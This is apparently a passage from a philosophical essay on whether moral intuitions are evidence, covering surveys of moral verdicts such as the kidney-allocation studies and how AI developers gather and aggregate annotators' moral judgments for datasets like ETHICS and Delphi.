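Propositionalists avoid the gap because their evidence is already about the surgeon. Their view also fits how moral philosophers write, since few of their arguments have premises about what anyone finds intuitive. Deutsch, who distinguishes the state from its content much as Williamson does, accepts that the content of an intuition can be evidence but denies that the state is. (He and Herok also deny that philosophers ever appeal to intuitions as evidence for their contents, but that is a dispute about what philosophers do.)

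Propositionalists have difficulty explaining why "the surgeon must not operate" counts as evidence when other propositions do not. A utilitarian could offer "the surgeon may operate" as evidence that only results matter. The propositionalist can reply that this second proposition is false and the first is true. That may be correct, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure about the case choose between them.

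Deutsch answers that philosophers support their verdicts on cases with arguments. A critic of the surgeon might argue that he violates the young man's right not to be killed. But someone can ask why we should accept that people have this right, and the arguments have to stop somewhere.

Herok suggests that they stop at common ground, meaning claims that the writer assumes readers already accept. A writer can state without argument that Tehran is closer to Isfahan than to Shiraz, and nobody would say that the claim rests on intuition. But anyone who doubts that claim can check a map, and the claim about the surgeon can't be checked in a similar way. Common ground explains why a premise is useful in a discussion, but not why anyone is justified in believing it. In a society of slave-owners, the claim that slavery is permissible might be common ground, but that wouldn't justify anyone in believing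 it.

### Giving the state and the proposition different jobs

Pust's later view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats both the mental state and the proposition as evidence. Having the intuition that the operation is wrong gives a person some justification for believing that it is wrong. They can then use the proposition that it is wrong to support or undermine theories, for example as a premise against act utilitarianism.

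The same thing happens when you look out of the window and take an umbrella. Your reason for taking it is that it is raining, not that you are having a visual experience. But if someone asks why you think it is raining, you will mention what you see. Cekiera similarly proposes that the intuitive judgment is the evidence and the intuition is its source.

On Pust's view, the person does not have to infer that the operation is wrong from the premise "I have the intuition that it is wrong". If they did, they would also need a reason to think the premise supports the conclusion, and they would probably accept that reason because it struck them as true. The view therefore differs from the argument about people, even though both start with the intuiting. The view also does not make p certain. The intuition might justify a confidence of 0.73 in p, and confidence in act utilitarianism would then fall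 to 0.22, as in the table.

This answers Williamson's complaint, because the evidence against utilitarianism is now a claim about the surgeon. It also explains why "the surgeon must not operate" counts as evidence for people who have the intuition, while "the surgeon may operate" does not. But part of the gap problem remains, because a sceptic can still ask why having an intuition justifies belief when wanting something to be true does not.

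Cath's *Evidence and Intuition* (2012) offers a version for philosophers who, like Williamson, think that a person's evidence is whatever they know. A correct intuition can be a way of knowing a proposition, which then becomes part of the person's evidence. If the surgeon would act wrongly, a reader can know this by intuition and use it to reject act utilitarianism.

However, two readers could then have the same experience but different evidence. Suppose one has a correct intuition about the surgeon, and the other has a mistaken intuition about another case, which therefore gives them no knowledge. Williamson would accept this result, since he denies that people can always tell what their evidence is. It will seem wrong to anyone who thinks both readers are equally reasonable in believing what strikes them as true.

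Anna is a harder case for the knowledge-based version. Knowing something ordinarily requires believing it, and she does not believe that the shove is wrong. So even if the shove is wrong, she does not know that it is, and the proposition is not part of her evidence. Her firm belief in utilitarianism has apparently been enough to remove evidence against it. On Pust's version, her intuition still gives her some justification for believing that the shove is wrong, and she has to decide whether her arguments outweigh it. That is closer to how most people would describe her situation.

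### Whether other people's intuitions count

If an intuiting is evidence, it should not matter whose it is. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux use this point against psychologism in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*. When a friend with good eyesight seems to see rain, you will normally conclude that it is raining. But philosophers do not usually conclude that a claim is true because their colleagues find it intuitive, however many do. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux infer that philosophers do not treat intuitings as evidence for their contents.

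Pedersen (2015), in *A Defense of the Evidential-Role View of Intuitions*, replies that we do not always trust what other people seem to see either. We discount a person's report if they are colour-blind, were looking through fog or often lie. Philosophers may likewise discount a colleague's intuition because they suspect it comes from the colleague's theory.

He also points out that people rarely need anyone else's intuitions. If you missed a car accident, you have to rely on witnesses because it will not happen again, but anyone can consider the transplant case for themselves at any time. So philosophers' preference for their own intuitions does not show that they would ignore other people's if they had none of their own, or if their own were unclear.

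Thomson is Pedersen's main example of a philosopher who does rely on other people. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert the trolley only by using a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. Thomson did not find it obvious that this was permissible, but other people told her that it clearly was, and she was inclined to agree.

Herok instead says Thomson agreed because the man's right to his nail file is trivial, not because her friends were confident. In another version, the man on the side track is a convalescent having a picnic, and the mayor has promised him that no trolley will ever come that way. Thomson's friends thought the mayor could divert the trolley onto him. She was surprised, remained unconvinced, and looked for the reasons behind their verdict.

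So Thomson responded to her friends' verdicts by looking for reasons she had missed, rather than simply deferring to them. Looking would have been pointless if she thought the verdicts had no connection with the truth. Herok himself compares intuitions to a detective's hunch, which no one would present in court but which shows her where to look. A hunch can do that only if it makes a suspect's guilt more likely, and on Climenhaga's definition that makes it evidence.

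In *A partial defence of descriptive evidentialism about intuitions*, Andow (2017) mentions the many anecdotes about philosophers who ask their classes and audiences whether a claim is intuitive. These philosophers may be using the answers as evidence, or they may only want to know whether the claim will persuade people.

To separate these explanations, suppose you must choose between two acts, A and B, without knowing what they are. You learn only that a hundred thoughtful people considered the choice separately and that A struck all of them as wrong. You would surely choose B. You cannot be consulting your own intuition, and you have nobody to persuade. But you might be relying on what the hundred people *believe*, since people usually believe what strikes them as true.

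Anna's case is useful here because her intuition conflicts with her belief. If a hundred committed utilitarians said that the shove still seemed wrong to them, their reactions would be evidence that it is wrong, though their belief that it is right might be evidence on the other side. People usually discount a colleague's intuition on the grounds that it came from the colleague's theory, but these reactions go against the utilitarians' theory. It therefore seems reasonable to give them more weight than the same reactions from people whose theory forbids the shove.

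The numerical example also suggests why another person's agreement often makes little difference. If two philosophers had the same teachers and read the same articles, their intuitions are not independent, so when they agree, the second intuition may add almost nothing to the first. Disagreement can matter more. In the table, one person who does not find the operation wrong lowers p from 0.73 to 0.43. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux are right that philosophers seldom defer to one another, but this does not show that other people's intuitions have no evidential weight.

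### How the answer depends on what an intuition is

Climenhaga's definition of evidence applies to any state that people are more likely to be in when its content is true. Beliefs, inclinations, seemings and emotions could all meet this condition, so the numerical example does not support one account of intuition over another. Pust's view is narrower because it requires a state that can justify a belief without serving as a premise.

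As Stratton-Lake observed, an intuition that is a belief cannot justify that same belief. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux make a similar point about the belief that all humans are mortal. My evidence that Socrates is mortal includes the fact that all humans are mortal, but not the fact that I believe they are. So if intuitions are beliefs, the natural view of one's own intuitions is propositionalism, on which the evidence is the proposition rather than the mental state. Other people's beliefs can still be evidence in the way that testimony is.

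An inclination to believe does not obviously justify anything either. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux compare "I believe it because I find it intuitive" to "I ate the cake because I really wanted to", which explains why the person ate the cake but doesn't show that the cake was good. If they are right, an inclination is evidence only when inclinations of that kind tend to be correct, and the person needs some reason to think they do.

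Seemings fit Pust's view best, since their defenders already hold that people have some justification for believing what seems true to them. Kauppinen can say the same about emotions, because he thinks they present acts as wrong. Audi holds that adequate understanding of a self-evident proposition justifies belief in it, so the intuiting may be only a sign that the person has understood the proposition.

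On Ludwig's account, only a correct exercise of conceptual competence counts as an intuition, so the chance of having the intuition that p when p is false is 0 rather than 0.3, and a genuine intuition makes p certain. But people cannot easily tell whether they are having a genuine intuition. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that their verdict on the surgeon is one can infer only that the verdict is at least 70 per cent likely to be true.

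Some accounts leave no proposition to serve as evidence. The vague feelings that McGahhey and Van Leeuwen describe might be evidence that a case deserves more thought, but a propositionalist has nothing to cite until the person interprets them. The problem is greater if, as some philosophers think, moral attitudes are like booing and have no content that could be true or false. Andow notes that intuitions about the transplant case could not then be evidence in the usual sense. Someone who boos the surgeon could still ask a utilitarian to have consistent attitudes, but this would not be an argument that the operation is wrong.

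## What a survey of moral verdicts records

If other people's intuitions are evidence, an obvious way to collect them is to describe a case to many people and count their answers. Before ticking a box, respondents work out what the case involves, and it strikes them in some way. They then form a judgment, match it to the options, and decide what to report. Any of these steps can make the answer differ from the intuition.

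In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people questions such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain ten years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, is underweight, and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years, is obese, and could work 40 hours. The participants answered this question many times over two weeks, and 53 per cent of their answers favoured Patient A.

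In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and gave them a version of this choice. Twelve chose A, and the interviewees also explained how they had decided.

### From the case to the box

The interviewees interpreted the same features differently. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient needed the kidney urgently, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others as a reason in fairness to put that patient first. One person imagined that A's dependant was a child, who would be a young adult by the time A died. Two people who choose A may therefore have different patients in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such differences in interpretation among the standard worries about surveys, along with the possibility that respondents use one word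 for different concepts, as when someone calls an act "wrong" but means only that it was unwise.

Even when people understand a case in the same way, one person may have two conflicting intuitions about it. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) imagines a town that forbids making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Knobe had the intuition that she broke the rule and also the intuition that she didn't. He thinks this is common with questions that philosophers have long disputed, including the footbridge case. One mental process may evaluate the shove by its results and another may treat pushing people as bad in itself, which would give the same person both intuitions. If the survey allows only one answer, some further process has to select it.

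Knobe's evidence includes a study by Flanagan and colleagues, who gave each participant four cases in which the wording of a rule conflicted with its purpose. Most participants sided with the wording in some cases and the purpose in others. Knobe's hypothesis predicts this, but it would also happen if people had only one intuition about each case and that intuition varied from case to case. Knobe acknowledges this possibility and calls the evidence inconclusive.

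People may also reason their way to a verdict. One interviewee gave each patient points for their advantages. Another thought that the considerations for A and B cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longest. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, most people said they had done something closer to following if-then rules or weighing the features than to going with their gut. They may have been reconstructing their reasoning, since they had just spent much of the interview giving reasons. But if they were right, their verdicts were conclusions of conscious reasoning, which most accounts do not count as intuitions.

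The respondent then has to choose an option. Boerstler's participants could not answer that either patient would do, so someone with no preference gave the same answer as someone who was sure. One interviewee chose A but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." *A slugfest of intuitions* (2013) raises a similar problem with experiments in the philosophy of language, where asking only whether a sentence is true or false can hide differences of degree.

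Finally, people may have reasons to report something other than what they think. A respondent who believes that the shove is permissible might tick "wrong" because "permissible" sounds like approval. Knobe describes an experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues in which participants could win money by giving the same answer as another participant. They became more likely to side with the wording of a rule, presumably because they expected the other person to do so, rather than because the cases now struck them differently. The researchers had asked the kidney interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, and some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

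### Bengson's objection and a reply

In "Experimental Attacks on Intuitions and Answers" (2013), Bengson objects to the assumption that survey answers express intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he argues that many answers are plausibly the product of guesses, hunches or inferences. Some experimental philosophers argue that intuitions are unreliable because people's answers vary with things that should make no difference, such as the order of the questions. If the answers are guesses, this variation is not evidence that intuitions are unreliable. The objection is weaker if intuitions are simply opinions, as Lewis thought, because even an inferred answer would then express an intuition.

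One reply is that philosophers' own verdicts are open to the same doubt. Stich and Tobia, in *Experimental Philosophy and the Philosophical Tradition*, make this point against Herman Cappelen, who denies that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, but it applies to Bengson's objection too. An account like Ludwig's limits intuitions to products of conceptual competence, which excludes any judgment that depends partly on the order in which someone met two cases or on the messiness of the room. People do not notice such influences, so nobody can tell by reading Thomson's article whether her verdict on the surgeon was an intuition. Stich and Tobia prefer a broad account, on which a judgment is an intuition if people are ready to give it almost immediately and are not aware of any reasoning behind it.

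The messy room is a poor example, because the experiments on disgust have held up badly. But the reply doesn't depend on it, since a philosopher who writes that the surgeon must not operate could be applying a theory of rights or repeating what a teacher said. The reply shows that Bengson's doubt is no reason to trust philosophers' verdicts over other people's unless there is better evidence of where the philosophers' verdicts come from. It does not show that survey answers are intuitions. Sometimes there is better evidence for philosophers' verdicts. Bealer, for example, says that the naive comprehension axiom still seems true to him although he rejects it, and few questionnaires let people say anything like that.

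Researchers could instead discuss the cases with respondents, as Kauppinen recommended in 2007. Many experimental philosophers think this would contaminate the data. The kidney interviews give some support to both views. They revealed assumptions that a questionnaire would have missed, but during the interviews four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether some feature of the patients mattered. One first said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

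### "Is it wrong?" and "Does it seem wrong?"

The wording of a question affects which mental state people are likely to report. Here is how four people might answer three questions about the footbridge, if they understood "seem" as Bealer does.

| Respondent | Is the shove wrong? | Does it seem wrong? | How confident are you of your verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical reader | Yes | Yes | Very |
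| Anna, the convinced utilitarian | No | Yes | Very |
| Someone who is only repeating what others have said | Yes | No | Perhaps very |
| A student torn between the case and a good argument for utilitarianism | Undecided | Yes | No verdict yet |

The typical reader and the person who is repeating what others have said give the same answer to "Is it wrong?" Anna gives a different one, although she shares the typical reader's intuition. Asking about confidence doesn't help, because it measures how firmly people hold their verdict, not how strongly the case strikes them. "Does it seem wrong?" is the right question in principle, but in ordinary English it can also mean "Do you think it's wrong, though you may not be sure?" Someone who hears it that way will report a tentative belief.

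There is little evidence about how much such differences matter. Cullen found that the answer options affected people's responses, but his question was about knowledge. In moral research, Koenigs and colleagues asked their patients "Would you ...?", whereas Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, and neither group tried both questions on the same cases. The kidney researchers asked people to choose between A and B, but not how the choice *seemed* to them.

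### The same choice, over and over

Most surveys ask each question once. In their main study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to make 60 choices about which patient should get a kidney in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who gave at least 300.

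Three of the six repeated choices were easy, because nearly everything favoured one patient. People made their usual choice in these at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three, including the choice between A and B, were hard. In these, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time on average. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent across all six. (In a smaller study, with 19 people and simpler cases, answers were steadier.)

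Careless clicking does not explain the changes. After each choice, participants saw which patient was about to get the kidney and could go back, which they did in under 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds in the choice between A and B, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. The researchers used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and found that people switched more often when the two patients came out nearly equal by those weights.

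They also built statistical models of each person's choices. Models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice for about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73 per cent for models of different people. For a simulated respondent who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89 per cent. So people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. The true difference may be larger, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so had more data.

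Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Some relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a short cut, or have worked out what they cared about. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's answers changed.

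Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong that found similar changes outside kidney allocation, in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8 and 20 per cent of participants reversed their verdict on whether the person facing the dilemma should make the sacrifice.

### What a changed answer could mean

Suppose someone chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, having learned nothing new. If intuitions are simply beliefs, this person's intuition has changed. But it would be strange for a settled belief to change several times in two weeks, so the person probably never had one about these two patients and decided afresh each time. If they decided by counting points, neither verdict is an intuition on the narrower belief accounts.

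The inclination account fits the close calls particularly well. The person may be inclined to favour A, who has waited longer, and also B, who would live longer. Both inclinations could last all week. If they are almost equally strong, a slight change in either can reverse the choice without the person gaining or losing an intuition.

If intuitions are seemings, the change is harder to interpret. Perhaps A seemed the right choice on Monday and B on Thursday. Perhaps, as Knobe would suggest, it seemed on both days that each patient ought to have the kidney. Or perhaps neither ever seemed the right choice, and the person gave a verdict each time because they had to, without having an intuition. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person could keep switching answers without changing their mind.

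Ross would have expected people's answers to be less stable on hard choices than on easy ones, since he thought that conflicting considerations call for judgment. The near-perfect consistency on the easy choices fits this well. His view fits less well with the interviewees who changed their minds about whether dependants matter *at all*, though Ross could say that the relevance of dependants was never one of his self-evident principles.

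A sentimentalist might say that people's sympathies shifted between sessions, perhaps because their mood changed or they pictured a different patient more vividly. Neither team measured what participants felt, so their data can't be used to test this explanation.

### Learning what other people think

In the kidney studies, people changed their answers without learning anything relevant. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people learn only how others have judged a case. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Topics included money, family disputes and whether to tell a partner that one is a millionaire.

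Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict and a confidence rating. The researchers then showed some of them how many forum users had agreed and disagreed with their verdict, some how certain the users on each side had sounded, and some both. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3 per cent of judgments in the control group and 15.9 per cent in the group that saw only how the forum had divided. In the latter group, the figure was 27.3 per cent when most forum users had disagreed with the participant and 7.9 per cent when most had agreed. The information also made some people more confident. Among judgments that did not start at the highest confidence level, confidence rose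 for 25.9 per cent in this group and 8.6 per cent in the control group.

The participants had learned no new facts about the dilemmas and heard no new arguments, which suggests that their beliefs changed while the cases struck them just as before. Someone who treats other people's intuitions as evidence *should* become less confident on learning that most people disagree. One participant described a loss of confidence rather than a new impression of the case, explaining that the nearly even split had left them "a little uncertain either way".

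Some people may instead have reported a different verdict just to fit in. Others may have thought about the dilemma again and noticed something they had missed, as Thomson tried to do when her friends' verdicts surprised her, and the case may then have seemed different to them. Chen and colleagues concede that they could not use the participants' written explanations to separate conformity from other processes. Asking participants how the dilemma seemed to them before and after would have helped show whether only their confidence had changed.

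### What a better survey would ask

To tell intuitions from considered judgments, researchers would need to ask about both, more than once. They could first show respondents the Müller-Lyer lines and explain that one line can look longer even to someone who knows they are equal. They could then describe the footbridge case and ask respondents to rate separately how strongly the shove seems wrong and how strongly it seems permissible. Separate ratings would let people report conflicting intuitions, or none.

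Next, the researchers would ask whether the shove *is* wrong, allow "I can't decide" as an answer, and ask how confident people are. Half of the respondents should get this question before the one about how the shove seems, since people may adjust their second answer to match their first. The researchers should wait until the end to ask what people had assumed about the case, whether they had seen it before, and whether they had reached their verdict by applying a principle or weighing considerations. Asking earlier might prompt the reasoning that the researchers want to detect.

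All this would record a first judgment, which may not be a considered one. To give a considered judgment, respondents would need the conditions Rawls described, such as calm and enough information. The researchers could give them the best arguments on each side and a few days to think, then repeat both sets of questions. Bago and De Neys also collected an early and a late answer from each person, but both answers were verdicts.

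Some respondents might change their verdict after hearing the arguments but still rate the shove as seeming just as wrong as before. Their first answers would then be better evidence of their intuitions than their later verdicts, which would better reflect their considered judgments. If almost everyone's verdict and rating changed together, it would be hard to know whether people had no separate seeming to report or had taken "Does it seem wrong?" to mean "Is it wrong?"

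## What AI developers collect when people judge moral cases

Developers who want an AI system to handle moral questions usually start from people's answers. Some ask people to label short descriptions of acts as wrong or acceptable, and train a model on the labels. Others show people two replies from a chatbot, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to write more replies like the preferred ones. Researchers also set aside labelled cases to test whether a finished system answers as people did. People in the field call the labels annotations and those who supply them annotators.

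An annotator goes through the same steps as a survey respondent, so a label can differ from the annotator's intuition for the same reasons a survey answer can. But developers often merge several people's answers into one and treat the result as the correct answer, which survey researchers rarely do.

A preference between two replies is further still from a moral verdict. Methods based on such preferences have dominated work on making AI systems behave as people want, as Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues note in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). If someone prefers the reply that condemns the transplant surgeon, the choice alone doesn't show whether they agree with it or just find it clearer or kinder.

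### From the Moral Machine to Delphi

In the Moral Machine, an early large collection of moral judgments published in 2018, people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the answers showed consistent patterns in how people trade one outcome against another.

Two years later, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. For the part on commonsense morality, paid online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one and something not clearly wrong in the other. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The researchers took longer scenarios from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they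 were at fault. They added up the upvotes behind each verdict and kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

This part of the dataset captures something narrower than the commonsense moral intuitions that Hendrycks and colleagues say it covers. The writer of a short scenario starts with a verdict and invents a case to fit it, whereas Thomson's acquaintances started with the case. The five workers do respond to a case, but it was written to be easy. In another part of ETHICS, workers ranked experiences by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would find them, so their answers are guesses about other people.

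The researchers also left out divisive topics such as mercy killing, to avoid ambiguous dilemmas. The transplant case might pass their filter, since nearly everyone condemns the surgeon. But if four workers called the operation wrong and a utilitarian disagreed, the dataset would contain only the label "wrong".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments to train a system called Delphi. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. On cases outside its training data, its answers matched the crowd's 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then a leading language model.

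Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive and present it as an application of Rawls's 1951 procedure, which they describe as crowdsourcing the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. Rawls's conditions were much stricter. A crowdworker who reads the words "killing a bear", for example, cannot inquire into the facts or hear all sides, as Rawls required. Delphi's data are therefore verdicts, few of which could count as what Rawls called "considered judgments".

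### How several answers become one

More recent datasets use different questions and combine the answers in different ways. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas and chose which option the person should follow, and the majority choice became the label. For *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), people rated 229 acts on a five-level scale, and the researchers took the median of three ratings. *MM-SCALE* (2026) pairs acts with images, uses acceptability ratings from 1 to 5, and treats the mean as the ground truth. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on the same Reddit forum as ETHICS but records how the commenters divided.

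Much depends on the rule. Suppose five people rate two acts from −2 (clearly wrong) to +2 (clearly fine). They disagree sharply about pushing someone off the footbridge, but all think it mildly wrong to turn up late for dinner without apologising.

| Rule | The shove (−2, −2, −1, +2, +2) | Turning up late (−1 from everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Wrong | Wrong |
| Median | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −1 |
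| Keep only if four of five agree | Discarded | Wrong |
| Keep every answer | Three say wrong, two say fine | Five say wrong |

A majority vote or a median gives the same result for the shove as for bad manners. The mean separates them, but a mean of −0.2 could also come from five people who were all nearly neutral. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) scores annotations as −1, 0 or +1 so that conflicting ones cancel out, which is meant to make the labels more faithful. This works if one annotator made a mistake, but if both meant what they said, the resulting zero records their disagreement as indifference.

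Developers also lose information when they reduce graded scores to two labels. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models, not people, rate the acceptability of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1. They point out that two labels cannot capture these gradations, although they also use a threshold to convert scores into labels when measuring agreement. If the threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, while 0.51 and 0.98 get the same one. This matters because many scores fall near the middle. Llama 2 13B, for example, averaged 0.53 on dilemmas that the models jointly counted as acceptable and 0.40 on the rest, and its scores within each group typically varied by more than that difference.

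Collecting only one person's answer per entry can hide disagreement, as merging answers does. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) builds what it calls a human moral reference from 251,334 judgments, each by a single annotator, so nobody can tell from an entry whether a second person would have agreed.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues tested whether models that match people's labels also match people's reasons. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, and three annotators from a pool of five labelled each one. In the commonsense part, annotators who called an act morally wrong also ticked one or more of ten principles from Audi's version of Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, truthfulness and keeping promises. Seven language models completed the same forms.

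Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority label on 88 to 89 per cent of items. The annotators agreed with one another about 88 per cent of the time, so on labels alone the models look much like another annotator.

The researchers compared the principles people and models had ticked by dividing the number that both members of a pair ticked by the number that at least one ticked. For commonsense items, the average was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. For items about duties, it was 0.27 and 0.24. The annotators overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the models, although Machidon and colleagues emphasise how low the overlap with the models is.

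Items about excuses give better evidence. In one, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model chose "morally wrong", apparently in response to the theft. Across such items, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. This systematic difference is not visible in labels that record only whether an excuse was rejected. However, there were only five annotators, with broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so their answers cannot show how typical the human pattern is.

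The ticked reasons don't show what produced anyone's verdict. Machidon and colleagues treat the models' ticks as expressed reasons, not as a record of internal reasoning. The same limit applies to people, as the dispute over moral dumbfounding showed.

### People who would rather flip a coin

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied hesitation by giving language models 14 choices between two kidney patients, taken from an earlier study of human participants. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model answered the set 60 times. About 17 per cent of people's answers favoured the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models'.

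When the choices included flipping a coin, people used that option across most of the set, and the models hardly ever did. Rewording it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most of them. (Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.)

The researchers then trained four open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each person. With the coin available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent. But more than 60 per cent of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

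Letting people choose a coin flip records something that a forced choice conceals, but the response is hard to interpret. Some people may flip because they have conflicting intuitions, or none. Others may be convinced that a lottery is the only fair way to choose between two lives, which is a firm moral verdict. A model that learned to flip whenever people do would imitate both groups without distinguishing their reasons.

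### Anna fills in the form

Suppose Anna, the utilitarian to whom the shove still seems wrong, takes a job as an annotator. The form describes the footbridge case and offers two boxes, "wrong" and "not wrong". She ticks "not wrong" if she takes the question to be about what she believes, and "wrong" if she takes it to be about how the case strikes her. Either answer is sincere, but whether it records her intuition depends on what intuitions are.

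| Account of intuition | If she ticks "not wrong" | If she ticks "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Her belief, which is also an intuition if any opinion counts as one | Nothing that she believes, so no intuition of hers |
| Inclination to believe | The stronger of two inclinations | The weaker inclination, which is her intuition that the shove is wrong |
| Intellectual seeming | A belief that conflicts with her intuition | Her intuition |
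| Product of understanding | A conclusion from her theory | At most, her grasp that killing the man counts against the shove |
| Emotion | A belief that conflicts with what she feels | Her disapproval, if it is of the moral kind |

The understanding account fits the form worst, because Ross would not think either box records a self-evident truth. On Kauppinen's account, the "wrong" box records an intuition only if Anna is also disposed to blame people who don't share her disapproval.

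Suppose there are 100 annotators. Sixty find that the shove seems wrong and believe that it is. Another 24 are like Anna. The remaining 16 believe that it is permissible, and it doesn't seem wrong to them. If everyone reports a belief, 60 people tick "wrong". If everyone reports how the case seems, 84 do. If half of the people like Anna report a belief and the other half report how the case seems, 72 do. The majority label is "wrong" in all three scenarios. But if a developer keeps only cases with at least 80 per cent agreement, the same annotators, with the same seemings and beliefs, will cause the footbridge case to be kept if they report seemings and discarded if they report beliefs.

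A model trained on individual labels like these learns to predict which box similar annotators would tick under similar instructions. If the developer merges the labels first, the model learns to predict which box gets the most ticks. In either case, even perfect predictions would not show whether 72 ticks came from 72 people who believe that the shove is wrong or from the mixture just described.

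The model may also learn people's verdicts without learning what changes them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which someone can prevent harm only by breaking a moral rule. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good results of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the person deciding. They tested 22 models and ran a small survey in which 132 people answered versions of 20 dilemmas.

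All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. The effect was largest (12 percentage points) when the people at risk were close to the person deciding and smallest (8 points) when the results were spelled out, but spelling out the results had the largest effect on most models. Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not reliably change their answers where people did. GPT-4o Mini matched people on 65 per cent of the originals and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35 per cent, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's in two of the three variations.

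Variations like these could help to identify annotators like Anna. Her verdict depends on results, so making the large man her brother shouldn't change it as long as the results stay the same, even though the shove might well seem worse to her. An annotator whose verdict depends on how the case seems to them should be more likely to change their verdict.

### A fact about annotators or a claim about the shove

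Developers can treat a label as the fact that someone ticked "wrong" or as the claim that the shove is wrong. The first reading matches psychologism about evidence, and the second matches propositionalism. A model that answers "wrong" makes an error on the first reading if annotators would have said otherwise, and on the second if the shove is permissible, whatever annotators ticked.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their models predict widespread moral judgments, and they compare the commonsense task to predicting whether someone would react positively or negatively to a scenario. They also say that the task tests knowledge of what *should be*, as opposed to what is. The design supports the first claim. The second also requires the assumption that when four workers in five agree about an easy case, they are usually right. That is plausible for "I kicked my dog", which their example model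 classed as wrong, but much less plausible for anything in dispute.

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on what the labels are taken to be. If they are claims about the shove, people who choose different labels can't all be right, and a majority vote is a sensible way to reduce error as long as the annotators' mistakes are independent. Reddit upvotes probably don't meet that condition, because voters can read earlier comments, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment some people changed their verdicts after learning how the forum had divided. If the labels are facts about people, nobody has made a mistake, and a vote only discards information. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* keeps the whole distribution to study how well models reproduce it.

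*MM-SCALE* calls an average rating the ground truth, but it is harder to say what this means. The average describes a group of people and may not match the rating any of them gave. Showing that it also measures how acceptable the act really is would take a further argument. Machidon and colleagues are more careful, and describe their majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

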